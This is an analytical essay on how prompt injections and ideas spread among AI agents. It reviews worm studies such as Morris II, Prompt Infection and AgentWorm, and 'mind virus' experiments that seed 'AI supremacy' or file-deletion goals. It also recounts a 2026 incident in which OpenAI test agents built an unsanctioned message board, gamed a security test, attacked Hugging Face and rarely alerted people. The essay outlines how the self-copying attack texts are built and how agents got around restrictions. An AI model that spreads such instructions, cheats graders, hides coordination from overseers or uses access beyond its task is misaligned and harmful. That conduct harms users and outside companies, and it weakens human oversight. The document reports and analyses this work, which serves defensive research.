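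Authors haven't stopped hiding prompts in their papers either. In November 2026, Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reported that hidden prompts had reached published papers, and that a publisher had retracted one of them, from a biomechanics journal. Nick Brown, who looks for misconduct in research, found another prompt in a preprint, in tiny letters that matched the colour of a graph. The journal version of that paper didn't contain the prompt, which is consistent with Lin's suspicion about deleted text.

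David C's example of prompt injection, a job applicant who puts invisible text in a CV, has many real counterparts. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) reports hidden prompts in 2,030 of 196,682 résumés, or about 1%. In validation, about 14% of the files the detector flagged were false alarms, but the researchers think it missed enough others to make 1% an underestimate.

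### When the reader becomes a carrier

The authors' and applicants' instructions had served their purpose once a model wrote a review or a recommendation. If a model's output goes to another model, an instruction can spread further when it includes a request to copy it into that output.

Two studies from early 2024 introduced the idea. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi wrote text that acted as a worm, a program that spreads by copying itself, among AI email assistants. They called it Morris II, after a worm that disrupted the early internet in 1988. McHugh, Šekrst and Cefalu (2025) explain in *Prompt Injection 2.0* that Morris II exploited how assistants look up stored documents before they write, so the text could spread from one assistant to the next without a user doing anything. Gu and colleagues argued that a single doctored image could jailbreak a million agents that exchange pictures.

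Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, applied the idea to agents that work as a team. Their infectious text has four parts. One makes the agent drop its assigned job, and another gives it a harmful task, which may depend on the tools it has. A running note collects information as the text moves along, and a final part tells the agent to copy the whole text into its output. In a healthy team of *n* agents, the work is a series of different jobs:

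*f*₁ ∘ *f*₂ ∘ … ∘ *f*ₙ(*x*)

In an infected team, each agent applies the same function, *P*, to the previous agent's output, so the series reduces to *P*⁽ⁿ⁾(*x*, data).

A planted instruction that spreads between agents makes theft possible even when no single agent could carry it out. Suppose one agent reads web pages, another can open a customer database, and a third can run code that connects to the internet. An attacker who can reach only the web page plants the instruction there. The first agent passes it to the second, which adds customer records and passes everything to the third, which sends the records out. The user, who asked an ordinary question, sees none of this.

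Lee and Tiwari tested the attack on simulated teams built on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The first agent read an email, PDF or web page containing the text, and the others refined its output. They compared the attack with a version that contained an instruction for the first agent to relay to the second but did not copy itself.

When all agents could read the whole conversation, copying helped with scams, malware and disinformation. The copying version succeeded about 14% more often than the version without copying with GPT-4o, and about three times as often with GPT-3.5. It did worse at data theft in larger teams, perhaps because the agents had to reproduce a long text and coordinate a complicated job at once. The copying version succeeded about 20% less often when agents saw only part of the history than when they saw all of it, since a single agent that failed to pass on the text stopped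 it from spreading. But the version without copying struggled to get past the second agent under the same conditions.

Lee and Tiwari conclude that GPT-4o resists infection better than GPT-3.5 but does more damage once infected. Their evidence for better resistance is weak. They point out that GPT-4o ignored the attack in 66% of cases and GPT-3.5 in only 9%, but these figures break down the reasons that failed attacks failed and don't measure how often each model resisted. Overall, attacks succeeded less often against GPT-3.5. The claim about damage is more plausible, because an infected agent has to follow complicated instructions accurately and GPT-4o made fewer mistakes in copying them.

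### An infected town

Lee and Tiwari also simulated a town of 10 to 50 agents that talked in random pairs. They infected one agent by overwriting its instructions, and the infection then spread through conversation. It reached every agent after an average of 4.7 turns in a town of 10, 6.3 in a town of 20, and about 11 in a town of 50. Because the agents met in pairs, the number infected could at most double each turn, so reaching everyone would have taken at least four turns with 10 agents and six with 50.

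Whether the infection lasted depended on which memories the agents recalled. Each agent recalled three at a time, and the software chose them by how recent, relevant and important they were. A language model rated their importance from 1 to 10. GPT-4o normally gave the infectious text a 1.9, and the infection died out after a few turns. When the researchers added a request for a high rating to the text, GPT-4o gave it a 10 every time, and the infection spread through the town. The rating model followed an instruction in the text it was supposed to judge, much as the chatbots that reviewed doctored manuscripts did.

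Lee and Tiwari proposed defending against the attack by labelling each agent's messages with its name, so that the next agent wouldn't mistake them for the user's. Labelling alone reduced the attack's success by only 5%. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding that models judge who is speaking mostly by how a text sounds and hardly at all by its label.

Tagging worked much better when combined with other defences. It let through 3% of attacks when paired with an instruction never to change the user's request, and none when paired with special symbols marking the text of other agents. The second result deserves some suspicion because the symbols alone had also stopped every attack until the researchers adapted the attack, after which 76% got through. The researchers wrote their attacks by hand and note that automatically generated ones might get past tagging as well. Later defences based on a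 message's origin enforce the distinction in code instead of relying on the model to follow a label.

### The arithmetic of spread

Whether an infectious text dies out or takes over depends mainly on how many new infections each infected agent causes. Epidemiologists call this the reproduction number, *R*. If an infected agent messages *k* others and infects each with probability *p*, then

*R* = *kp*

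An agent that messages five others with a 15% chance of infecting each causes 0.75 new infections on average. Those cause 0.56 more, which cause another 0.42, and so on. Over all generations, each original infection leads to only three others on average before the spread dies out.

If the chance is 30%, *R* is 1.5. Five generations later there are 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, new infections for each original one. Doubling the chance of infection moves *R* from below 1 to above it, so the infection grows exponentially instead of causing only a few extra cases. With five contacts, *R* reaches 1 when the chance is 20%. A defence that cut the rate from 30% to 15% would therefore end the spread, even though it still failed about once in seven attempts.

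This calculation assumes a steady supply of uninfected agents. In a closed group that supply shrinks, and infected agents increasingly message others that already carry the text. Once a third of an agent's contacts are infected, an *R* of 1.5 falls to 1 and the number of new infections stops growing. Lee and Tiwari saw this pattern in their town, where the infection grew quickly at first and then levelled off.

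*R* is also only an average. If each attempt succeeds or fails independently, an outbreak that starts from one agent with five contacts and a 30% chance of infecting each still has about a 32% chance of dying out by luck. An attacker can make this less likely by starting with several agents.

### Worms on real agent software

Lee and Tiwari tested agents they had built themselves. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested OpenClaw, a program that runs an AI agent continuously on the user's own computer. OpenClaw has more than 40,000 active copies, and its agents can use dozens of messaging services, run commands and install add-ons that strangers have published. The researchers ran unmodified copies on an isolated network and tried to infect them through a web page, an add-on or a direct message from another agent.

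Across 2,250 trials with five models, the attack succeeded 63% of the time. A trial counted as a success only if the agent saved the instruction in its permanent settings, carried out a harmful command after restarting, and passed the instruction on. Saving the instruction matters because an ordinary injection disappears when its text drops out of the model's prompt. In a separate test, the researchers restarted 90 infected agents five times, and none removed the instruction.

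The table shows how often the attack succeeded on the first attempt and within three attempts. The last column multiplies the three-attempt rate by five contacts, as Zhang and colleagues do.

| Model | First attempt | Up to three attempts | *R* with five contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 62% | 84% | 4.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 78% | 3.9 |
| GLM-5 | 48% | 56% | 2.8 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 46% | 56% | 2.8 |
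| Kimi-K2.5 | 22% | 40% | 2.0 |

On these figures, the worm would spread even among agents running the most resistant model. But the researchers assumed the number of contacts, five, rather than measuring it. With two contacts, *R* would be 0.8 for Kimi and the worm would die out, while for MiniMax it would still be about 1.7. If infected agents stopped after one attempt, Kimi's *R* with five contacts would be only 1.1.

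The figures may also understate the spread, because an agent can pass the instruction on without carrying out the harmful command. Kimi ran the command in 48% of trials and passed on the instruction in 55%. Zhang and colleagues compare agents that only pass it on to people who carry a disease without symptoms. A filter that blocks dangerous commands would protect these agents' owners from the immediate damage but wouldn't stop the worm from spreading to others.

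The worm travelled further when it was copied exactly. When each agent sent the next one to the same add-on, the instruction arrived unchanged, and chains averaged 4.8 steps out of a possible five. When agents had to rewrite the instruction in a message, they in effect paraphrased it by accident. It became vaguer and less commanding, and chains averaged 3.0 steps. An attacker can avoid this by having agents share a link.

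OpenClaw could already run the agent in a sandbox, which isolates it from the rest of the computer, and doing so stopped the attack completely in the researchers' tests. But none of the public configurations they examined had turned on the controls that would have broken the cycle.

Zhang and colleagues say that the attack is "not a conventional jailbreak". The infected agent didn't give in to an argument for doing something it knew to be forbidden. It took another agent's message for a legitimate set-up instruction and reasoned sensibly from there. Its part resembles that of the recruiter's chatbot, except that it also recruits. (Agents can spread ideas by persuading each other too, without any text that demands to be copied.)

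The worm is written in plain language, so a monitor that reads messages between agents has a fair chance of spotting it. Lee and Tiwari acknowledge this weakness in their attack. A user may be less likely to notice it, because the last agent in a chain can leave out the copied text and show only a normal-looking answer that contains, for example, a malicious link.

Social networks for agents seem like good places for a worm to spread because many agents read the same posts. Zhang and colleagues list Moltbook, one such network, among the channels OpenClaw agents use, but in their experiments the messages passed through a simulated channel between agents on one computer. Their results therefore don't show that a worm has spread on Moltbook or how many agents it would reach there.

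A worm may be able to spread between different kinds of software. Zhang and colleagues adapted theirs to Hermes Agent, developed by a different team, and infected it at similar rates. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) also describes worms that cross between platforms, and finds that letting an agent read a file can be more dangerous than letting it write one. An agent that reads a poisoned file may follow the instructions in it and do damage, whereas computer security has traditionally treated reading as safer because a program that can only read a file can't damage it.

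Until recently, people wrote the infectious text. OpenAI has since trained a model, GPT-Red, to look for such attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes it as an automated way to find weaknesses in the company's other models before release. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-Red had found prompt injections that copied themselves between simulated agents through the agents' emails and files. Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, reports that OpenAI saw no effects outside the simulation and plans to train future models not to reproduce such text. The result shows that a model can now write the infectious text that Lee and Tiwari wrote by hand, but GPT-Red was trained to attack, so the result doesn't show that an ordinary agent would invent a worm.

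## Ideas that agents persuade one another to adopt

The worms in those experiments spread because agents treated text from other agents as instructions to carry out and copy. Agents can also pass on an idea because they have come to agree with it. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas and goals that spread this way, through messages anyone could read. They call an idea a mind virus if the agents that adopt it then act in ways that lead others to adopt it. A mind virus differs from a worm partly in degree, since the texts that started these outbreaks also told agents to spread the idea. But the agents discussed the idea, put it in their own words and sometimes questioned it before accepting or refusing it.

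### A coding team with one convert

In the first experiment, six agents shared a software project for 30 turns each. Five of them took tasks from a common queue, edited shared files, ran commands, sent each other private messages and kept notes in a memory file. The sixth could only send messages. It had a different system prompt, called a seed, which set out an ideology and urged the agent to spread it.

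Two of the ideologies were concern for whales and concern for the welfare of AI systems, which the researchers considered harmless. The other two were world dominance by one country (China, the United States or Germany, depending on the version) and "AI supremacy", the liberation of AI systems and their dominance over people.

There were two layouts. In the fully connected one, the seeded agent could message all five teammates. In the "separate" one, it could message only one teammate, which could message the other four. The separate layout is closer to a company where outsiders can contact only a few agents, such as the one that answers email, and those agents have to pass an idea along for it to spread further.

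Guessing which wording will spread is hard, so the researchers used an evolutionary search. A language model rewrote a pool of candidate seeds, they tested each new version in four trials, and the versions that spread best went into the next round. A search typically ran for nine rounds. The researchers used Kimi K2.5, an open model, for the rewriting because Claude models refused to do it.

The researchers used an agent's memory file to decide whether it had adopted an ideology. At the end of each trial, the software told the agent that its context was about to be wiped and asked it to write down what was important to it. Another model scored the file from 0 to 3, and only a 3 counted as infection. An agent that only retold a story about whales scored 1. To score 3, it had to take up the cause itself, for example by proposing its own conservation measures.

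### What the team adopted

"AI supremacy" spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 32B, but not among those running GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Haiku 4.5. Two of the paper's four authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the other two were in its fellowship programme. The harmless ideologies spread more widely. Haiku agents, for instance, readily adopted the cause of whales, but every attempt to evolve a harmful seed that worked on them failed.

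Few agents adopted the idea in the separate layout. The agent in the middle often accepted it but failed to convert the other four, though it succeeded in some trials. It had only heard the idea from the seeded agent, which had the full text in its system prompt and no other work to do. The researchers had also selected their seeds in the fully connected layout, where a seed could score well even if no converted agent went on to persuade others. The result therefore shows that these seeds spread poorly through an intermediate agent, but not how well seeds selected for that task would spread.

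A memory file is imperfect evidence of what an agent will do. The software prompted agents to write the notes after a long exchange about the ideology, and many of the notes read like science-fiction role-play. Papadopoulos and colleagues had tried other measures and found them worse. Judging the whole transcript gave noisy results, because agents sometimes went along with an idea in messages without adopting it. Direct questions at the end confused some models.

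In one trial, Haiku agents infected with concern for whales designed software for interpreting whale calls and planned to contact whale researchers, but couldn't because they had no email. Gemini agents infected with "AI supremacy" abandoned their tasks and wrote manifestos. They often edited a start-up file so that their message would reappear, or wrote programs to copy it into other files. In one of 20 trials, they sent a command to an internal service of the cloud platform that hosted them. None of this did any damage outside the experiment.

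Infected agents also often discussed converting, isolating or "purging" teammates that hadn't joined. Some of these conversations were between two agents that had started the trial with ordinary instructions. The conversations are stronger evidence of a changed goal than a slogan in a memory file, because the agents were planning against teammates they were supposed to be helping.

Persuasion can also redirect more ordinary work. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that a research agent changed direction about 21 percentage points more often when they told another agent to talk it into an unproductive line of research.

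### A chain of agents with no memory

In a large network, agents may meet once, exchange a few messages and forget the conversation. Papadopoulos and colleagues simulated this with a chain of agents. An agent infected with an idea talked to a fresh one for ten turns each. The software then erased the conversation and left only the files on each agent's computer. If the fresh agent's files now contained the idea and a reason to spread it, that agent started up again and talked to the next one.

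Two of the seeds from the coding team, "AI supremacy" and the German version of national dominance, failed to infect even the first new agent. Three others survived ten meetings but had lost most of their ideology by then. The researchers tested for the ideology by asking infected agents questions that would bring it out, such as how to answer a friend who thinks China is superior.

They then evolved new seeds in the chain itself. Some seeds stayed mostly intact for ten meetings, while others changed as in a game of telephone. In one chain, agents first told each other that their existence depended on American technology, and several meetings later that it depended on the Linux software they ran on. An "AI supremacy" seed turned into a protocol for waiting until humans decided what the agents should do. In such cases the idea spread as well as before, in a version that agents found easier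 to accept.

The researchers also tried five seeds meant to spread an action instead of a belief. Four spread among both Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku agents: advertising a cryptocurrency in a text file, secretly altering a programming tool so that it tagged people's files, deleting a user's files, and running an installation script from an unknown source. Haiku had resisted every harmful ideology, but a seed that presented deletion as routine tidying could get it to delete files. The fifth seed, for stealing secrets, failed on Haiku and had some success on Gemini.

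The table compares four of the models.

| Model | "AI supremacy" in the coding team | Actions in the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Spread | Spread |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Did not spread | Spread |
| GPT-5.4 | Did not spread | Spread about as well as with Haiku |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Did not spread | Did not spread |

The contrast for Haiku comes partly from the search, because the researchers evolved most of the action seeds on Haiku and the harmful ideologies on Gemini. But the searches for harmful ideologies on Haiku had failed, so the framing probably matters too. A model can easily recognise that it should refuse a call for machines to rule over people, but it may not recognise that it should refuse a destructive chore.

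GPT-5.4's results are a reason not to assume that more capable models are safe. Sonnet was the most resistant model. Even when its settings already contained the seed, Sonnet refused to follow the seed, removed it and warned the other agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro also resisted strongly, though less so when its settings were blank.

Those settings were the main route of infection. The set-up included a file, borrowed from OpenClaw, that describes an agent's personality and goals and is added to its system prompt every time it wakes. Of the agents infected with an action seed, 88% had saved it in this file, and they infected the next agent in 55% of meetings. The other 12% had saved it elsewhere and infected the next agent in only 17% of meetings, mostly because they never tried to pass it on. An agent that copies another's message into this file gives that message the authority of a system prompt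 from then on. At a 55% success rate, an infected agent would need only two contacts to cause more than one new infection on average.

Agents with blank settings were easier to infect. Agents with tasks to do spread the idea less, usually because they got absorbed in their projects and forgot to mention it. Agents told that they were on a social network became more suspicious of what they read there.

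### A short warning

The most effective countermeasure was a paragraph in the agent's settings with a warning that some agents carry ideas that try to spread themselves, and an instruction not to comply with any request to do something and pass it on. The researchers used their first draft of the paragraph. In the chain, it stopped the action seeds completely. Some of the warned agents persuaded the infected agent to remove the seed from its own settings.

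The researchers then ran their evolutionary search again, this time against Haiku agents that had the warning. The model rewriting the seeds could read the full conversations. After 15 generations and more than 150 seeds, none had spread past the first new agent. The best seed infected that agent about 5% of the time.

Papadopoulos and colleagues have a plausible explanation for why the warning works. Every seed that spread well contained a clear request to pass it on, and a seed without one soon died out because agents stopped mentioning it. The warning describes exactly this request, so removing the request to avoid detection would also remove the seed's means of spreading. An idea that spread without such a request might still get through. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* similarly describes the risks in *Mind Viruses* as easy to mitigate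 at present, but spread through subliminal associations as much harder to filter. In the favourite-number experiment, though, the first agent had openly asked the others to keep mentioning the number, and a warned agent might have noticed that request.

The near-total immunity comes from tests of actions in the chain. The researchers didn't test the warning in the coding team, and they repeated the search on only one model. They also acknowledge that somebody might combine a seed with a jailbreak that gets the agent to ignore its settings. The warning is also so broad that an agent following it literally would refuse a request to install a security update and tell the rest of the team, because that request has the same form as a mind virus. One warned agent rejected a message, then apologised in case it had misread a genuine test.

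### Beliefs that need company

The reproduction number used for worms treats each contact as a separate chance of infection. Beliefs may spread differently, because hearing the same claim from several agents can be more convincing than hearing it from one. Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, measured this by telling an agent how many of its ten peers accepted a claim, such as a forecast of the next day's temperature in Boston. The probability that the agent accepted the claim stayed low until the number of believers neared a threshold, then rose steeply. For a plausible forecast, the threshold was three peers if they were experts and about nine if they were unreliable. Agents instructed to be sceptical never accepted the claim, however many peers did, which fits the success of the warning.

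In simulated groups of 30 agents, a belief near the threshold reached 67% of the group when neighbours mostly knew each other, compared with 43% when connections were random. In a tight cluster, several believers can influence the same doubter. Once the whole group held the belief, it persisted even after the researchers removed the permanent believers who had introduced it. These agents ran on two small models and saw only a count of believers, with no arguments, so the experiment is better evidence about social pressure than about persuasion. Still, it supports Papadopoulos and colleagues' concern that if a large share of a network is infected, an operator may have to reset most of the infected agents at once, because any that remain can reinfect the rest.

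### Resonance, nodes and awakening

The seeds and the writing of the agents that adopted them shared an odd style, whatever the idea was. Both discussed consciousness and memory surviving erasure, described agents as "nodes" in a network that had to align, used words such as resonance, echo and frequency, and included made-up protocols that sounded technical. Even the whale seeds described the agent as the carrier of an ancient memory.

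Most of this language was there from the start, rather than evolving because it is contagious. The researchers compared their successful seeds with unselected first drafts. Themes of consciousness or persistence appeared in 99% of the successful seeds and 96% of the drafts, while resonance appeared in 22% and 29%. When the researchers removed the parts of the drafting instructions that hinted at such themes, consciousness fell to 53% but resonance hardly changed. Most other models they asked to write seeds used similar language, with Llama 3.3 as the main exception. Language models seem to associate this style with ideas that spread, but nobody knows why.

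The mystical style may still help a little. Harmful ideologies usually spread less well after a model rewrote the seeds in plainer language, perhaps because the mysticism had made them easier to accept. The action seeds mostly did about as well in plainer language. In a separate test on two open models, the researchers strengthened the internal activity pattern associated with the style, and the models contacted other agents much more often. But the seeds used to find this pattern may also have urged agents more strongly to spread the message than the plain versions they were compared with, so the style itself may not be the cause.

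The same themes had appeared the year before in chatbots' conversations with people. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) describes chatbot personas, mostly on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that claimed to have awakened and talked at length about spirals, recursion and consciousness. Many users took up their persona's projects. They posted "seeds" online, short prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in other people's chatbots, and "spores", which stored a particular persona so that someone could restore it. Some users moved a persona from ChatGPT to another company's model, often at the chatbot's suggestion.

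The evidence for contagion is weak, although this looks like a mind virus with people as the carriers. Lopez searched hundreds, possibly thousands, of Reddit accounts by hand and found few full transcripts. The essay doesn't count cases or compare them with a control group. Lopez tried a few of the seeds, and about half the time they produced a persona of this kind. This shows that a seed can work, but not that most personas came from one. Lopez thinks the main themes arose independently in most cases. The results in *Mind Viruses* make that more likely, since models readily produce this language without getting it from anyone. The phenomenon also declined noticeably after OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, which suggests that it depended heavily on that model.

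A commenter on the essay objected to the comparison with parasites. The commenter argued that people who believe a chatbot is a sentient being in distress have an ordinary reason to help it, so their belief is what needs explaining. Lopez replied that the users' good intentions don't change how the personas behave. A later essay, *Persona Parasitology*, notes that the parasite account had so far been fairly descriptive and asks what it would predict.

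There is better evidence that such personas exist. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots, and found that the chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages. The researchers recruited many of these people from a support group, so the figure doesn't measure how common the behaviour is among ordinary users. It also doesn't indicate whether seeds spread from one chatbot to another.

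### Attempts on a real network

Papadopoulos and colleagues looked for mind viruses in 1.4 million posts on Moltbook, the social network for agents, up to March 2026. They excluded about half the posts, which belonged to one spam campaign. Among the rest, they found roughly 2,000 posts in which 400 authors seemed to be trying to start something that would spread.

None of these attempts to spread an idea had clearly succeeded. In the most prominent case, posts asked agents to write in a particular forum, remember to keep writing there and pass the invitation on. A few agents complied, but seven accounts that posted in the same rhythm wrote most of the messages, and the forum went quiet soon after they stopped. A mock religion called Crustafarianism lasted slightly longer without its main promoter, though people who had read about it may have helped keep it going. The researchers call their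 analysis rough, and a search for explicit requests to spread an idea would miss subtler requests.

The researchers did no better on their own copy of the network. Some seeds infected an agent that read them in a post, but that agent's own posts mixed the idea with everything else it had read and never infected another agent. The researchers got one step further only by adding an installation script that overwrote the agent's settings, which is closer to an ordinary computer virus than to persuasion.

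The researchers conclude that mind viruses are a real but currently limited threat. A seed takes a lot of trial and error to make and may fail on a different model. Attackers also often don't need to spread one from agent to agent. An attacker who controls one agent in a coding team may already have access to the machine they all share, and on a social network it's easier to flood the site with posts. The researchers expect spreading between agents to become more useful to attackers if companies give permissions to specialised agents that outsiders can't contact directly.

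This seems a fair reading of the evidence, which comes from conditions that helped the idea spread. People placed the seed in the first agent after a search that discarded less successful versions. Most agents in the chain had nothing else to do, and all of them could edit their own settings. The experiments show that agents can convert one another once somebody has supplied a well-designed goal, but not how often a harmful goal would arise among agents that hadn't been given one, or how far it would then spread.

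### Why the messages could be open

The seeded agents did not need to hide their messages, because nobody was screening messages in the coding team or the chain. They had to persuade the other agent, and a hidden message would have made that harder. The receiver had to understand the idea, accept it and explain it to the next agent, which shared no code with anyone. Plain language also left room for reasons, flattery and pressure, which a hidden channel of a few bits per message could not carry.

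Like the worms, these attempts at persuasion are made in the open, so a monitor could catch them if it had been told what to look for and didn't adopt the ideas itself.

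## The agents' message board in the 2026 Hugging Face incident

In the mind-virus experiments, researchers planted a goal in one agent and searched for wording that would spread it. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing found one another without such help, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. They set up a message board, and about 700 of them went on, without any person telling them to, to attack the computer systems of Hugging Face, which distributes open AI software.

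OpenAI summarises its findings in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and also published a longer technical report. The main outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI gave METR free use of its models but did not otherwise pay it. OpenAI also set the limits of the inquiry and could remove non-public information from the report.

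Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, for most of the reading. They found that it made mistakes and often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, so METR's counts of motives and behaviours are approximate.

### From a note to an attack

On 12 May, during a training run, an agent that couldn't get a file it needed left the first note to other agents, asking any that found the file to upload it. It put the note in Artifactory, a service OpenAI's agents could use to install software packages. Many agents shared the same copy of the service, and by the next day others were finding such notes. By late June they were using this message board to trade ways around their restrictions. On 4 July their activity caused an Artifactory outage, and OpenAI rebuilt the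 service, which erased the messages.

OpenAI resumed its security tests on 7 July. The agents were taking ExploitGym, which requires an agent to break into a program through one specified weakness and bring back a hidden string of text as proof. On 8 July, agents discovered that they could create folders in the rebuilt service and write messages in the folder names. One agent had concluded that its task was impossible and asked for ideas. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had sent over a thousand messages.

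Agents then began looking for a way into Hugging Face, where they hoped to find material about the test. They got in on 11 July. Over the next two days they gained control of parts of the company's production systems and copied some private data and code. Early on 12 July, many agents stopped running at the same moment, for reasons METR could not establish. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

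METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main board, and together they sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an internal research model and the rest on Sol. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never used the board. Those that did had often found it while looking for a way to cheat, which makes them an unrepresentative sample.

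### What the messages did

METR sorted most of the board's traffic from 7 to 13 July into six kinds.

| Kind of message | Number |
|---|---|
| Information and ideas | 37,386 |
| Questions and requests | 19,261 |
| Results | 6,716 |
| Files | 5,161 |
| Coordination, such as claiming a job or asking others to wait | 3,810 |
| Automated logs | 3,115 |

About half the messages shared information, and only 5% were explicit coordination. The sorting relied mainly on how each message began, so an assignment written as a reply would count as information. The true share of explicit coordination may therefore be higher.

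News could lead agents to change what they were working on without anyone ordering them to. Early on 11 July, an agent confirmed that a first step into Hugging Face's systems had worked, and the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to more than 90%. One agent that joined dropped its existing project because the attack looked more important.

Agents also spread a mistake through the board. Within hours of the board's creation, they had worked out a shortcut to the hidden strings they needed. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and believed that the grader would also check how they had found each string, so they warned one another not to rely on the shortcut. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, and they could have passed by submitting the strings. Instead, hundreds of agents spent days trying to satisfy a check that didn't exist,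 and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of that effort. A deliberate lie posted on the board could presumably have had the same effect.

METR tried to measure how much messages influenced the agents, as well as how many there were. Each time an agent read a message and reacted to it, a model rated how much the agent had changed what it was doing, on a scale from 1 to 5. METR then squared the scores, so a 5 counted 25 times as much as a 1. The highest-scoring post was a bundle of code for one of the board's projects rather than an order. By the afternoon of 11 July, roughly 60% of the board's messages and files concerned the attack on Hugging Face, as did about 90% of the messages rated highly important.

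### A coordinator and its recruits

Some agents did give orders. About ten hours after the main board started, an agent whose name began with PHASEONE arrived with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget for it. The founder handed over its notes, and the new agent divided the work of fooling the grader into projects and sent hundreds of assignments to other agents. METR estimates that the new agent sent about 10% of the board's assignments while it was active.

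Agents that accepted the coordinator's assignments often delegated parts of them to others. METR sampled 30 runs at random and found that nine had at some point received an assignment that traced back to this coordinator. Because the sample was small, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 49%. Other agents took over as the main organisers of the attack and divided the attackers into what they called lanes, though the coordinator assigned some related jobs.

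Recruiters applied the clearest pressure. Some of the coordinator's projects needed an agent to run an experiment that would probably ruin its chance of passing, so the coordinator told certain agents to find volunteers among agents nearly out of budget. One recruit promised to take part, then tried to delay by two hours. Another agent told the recruit that it had already spoiled its chances, that the result would help hundreds of others, and that it should keep its word. The recruit had reasoned earlier, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." It decided to go ahead, although METR did not confirm that it took part.

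Messages could also restrain agents. One agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but worried that this would be manipulative and asked for consent on the board. Another agent vetoed the idea on ethical grounds, and the first dropped it. The veto prevented one kind of harm but didn't address the larger one, which was that both agents were using systems without permission.

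### Why agents joined

METR had its analysis agents label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack on the morning of 11 July, during the hour when the most agents joined. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the grader or getting access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Gaining shared resources or access | 66 |
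| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Restarting the program they were supposed to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Only a quarter of the agents mentioned an assignment or a division of labour. Nearly all gave a reason connected with their own test, though many had only a vague idea of how the attack would help. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully.

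Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. METR checked a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts and found no agent that concluded the attack was an intended part of the test. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another called the activity malicious and stayed out, and a third avoided the most destructive actions but kept attacking. These objections rarely changed much. Across all the transcripts, METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none tried. Some thought it wasn't their job or saw no way to do it, while others reported problems to the message board instead.

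### Goals passed from one agent to another

OpenAI identifies four patterns of misbehaviour behind the incident: cheating on tasks to earn a reward, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents. In the last pattern, an agent starts working towards another agent's goal, even if its own task doesn't call for it. OpenAI found that some agents stopped considering what would help them pass and began collecting information and access that might be useful to the group.

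In OpenAI's most direct example, an agent was about to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. It paused, reasoning that it should not do real harm to an outside company. Another agent then wrote "GO" on the board and set a six-minute deadline. OpenAI uses the exchange to show how agents that trust goals passed on by others could be manipulated.

Under OpenAI's *Model Spec*, text that an agent reads through a tool has no authority, but agents treated the board as an authority on what they could do. Some waited for another agent's permission before acting. One concluded that it was free to use access it had found because nobody on the board had forbidden it. On 13 July, an agent posted under another's name by mistake and set off a response it hadn't intended. Agents then began signing their messages cryptographically to prove who had given an order, though they didn't check whether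 any agent had the right to give one. By the end of the day, 19 agents had signed 429 messages.

In OpenAI's view, the agents went wrong by collaborating on separate tasks through an unapproved channel, not by communicating in itself. OpenAI trains models to divide work and exchange information through an official tool, and believes this training carried over into improvised channels. In one training run that contributed to the internal model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly level, but serious cases, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply.

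### Other explanations

The agents might have behaved much the same without influencing one another. Many had tasks they could not complete honestly. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other. The difficulty of the tasks explains why agents went looking for help, but not why they chose the same target. If OpenAI spread its tens of thousands of agents fairly evenly across the tasks, thousands had an unsolved task and never used the board, so difficulty can't be a sufficient explanation on its own.

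Training probably made the agents more willing to continue. OpenAI had trained the internal model to be persistent, and some training runs had rewarded it for finding unintended ways to complete a task. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to take part in the message board, but they also had more time to find it, so this pattern doesn't show that reasoning itself made them more willing.

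Weak safeguards also contributed to the incident, because OpenAI had switched off some of its usual protections to measure what the models could do. In preliminary tests afterwards, OpenAI gave agents the system prompt and software that its customers use, and their tendency to break into outside systems fell to less than 1% of its earlier level. This is strong evidence that ordinary instructions can limit this behaviour. But the comparison doesn't show how much the agents' messages contributed, because OpenAI changed the instructions and software, not the messages the agents received.

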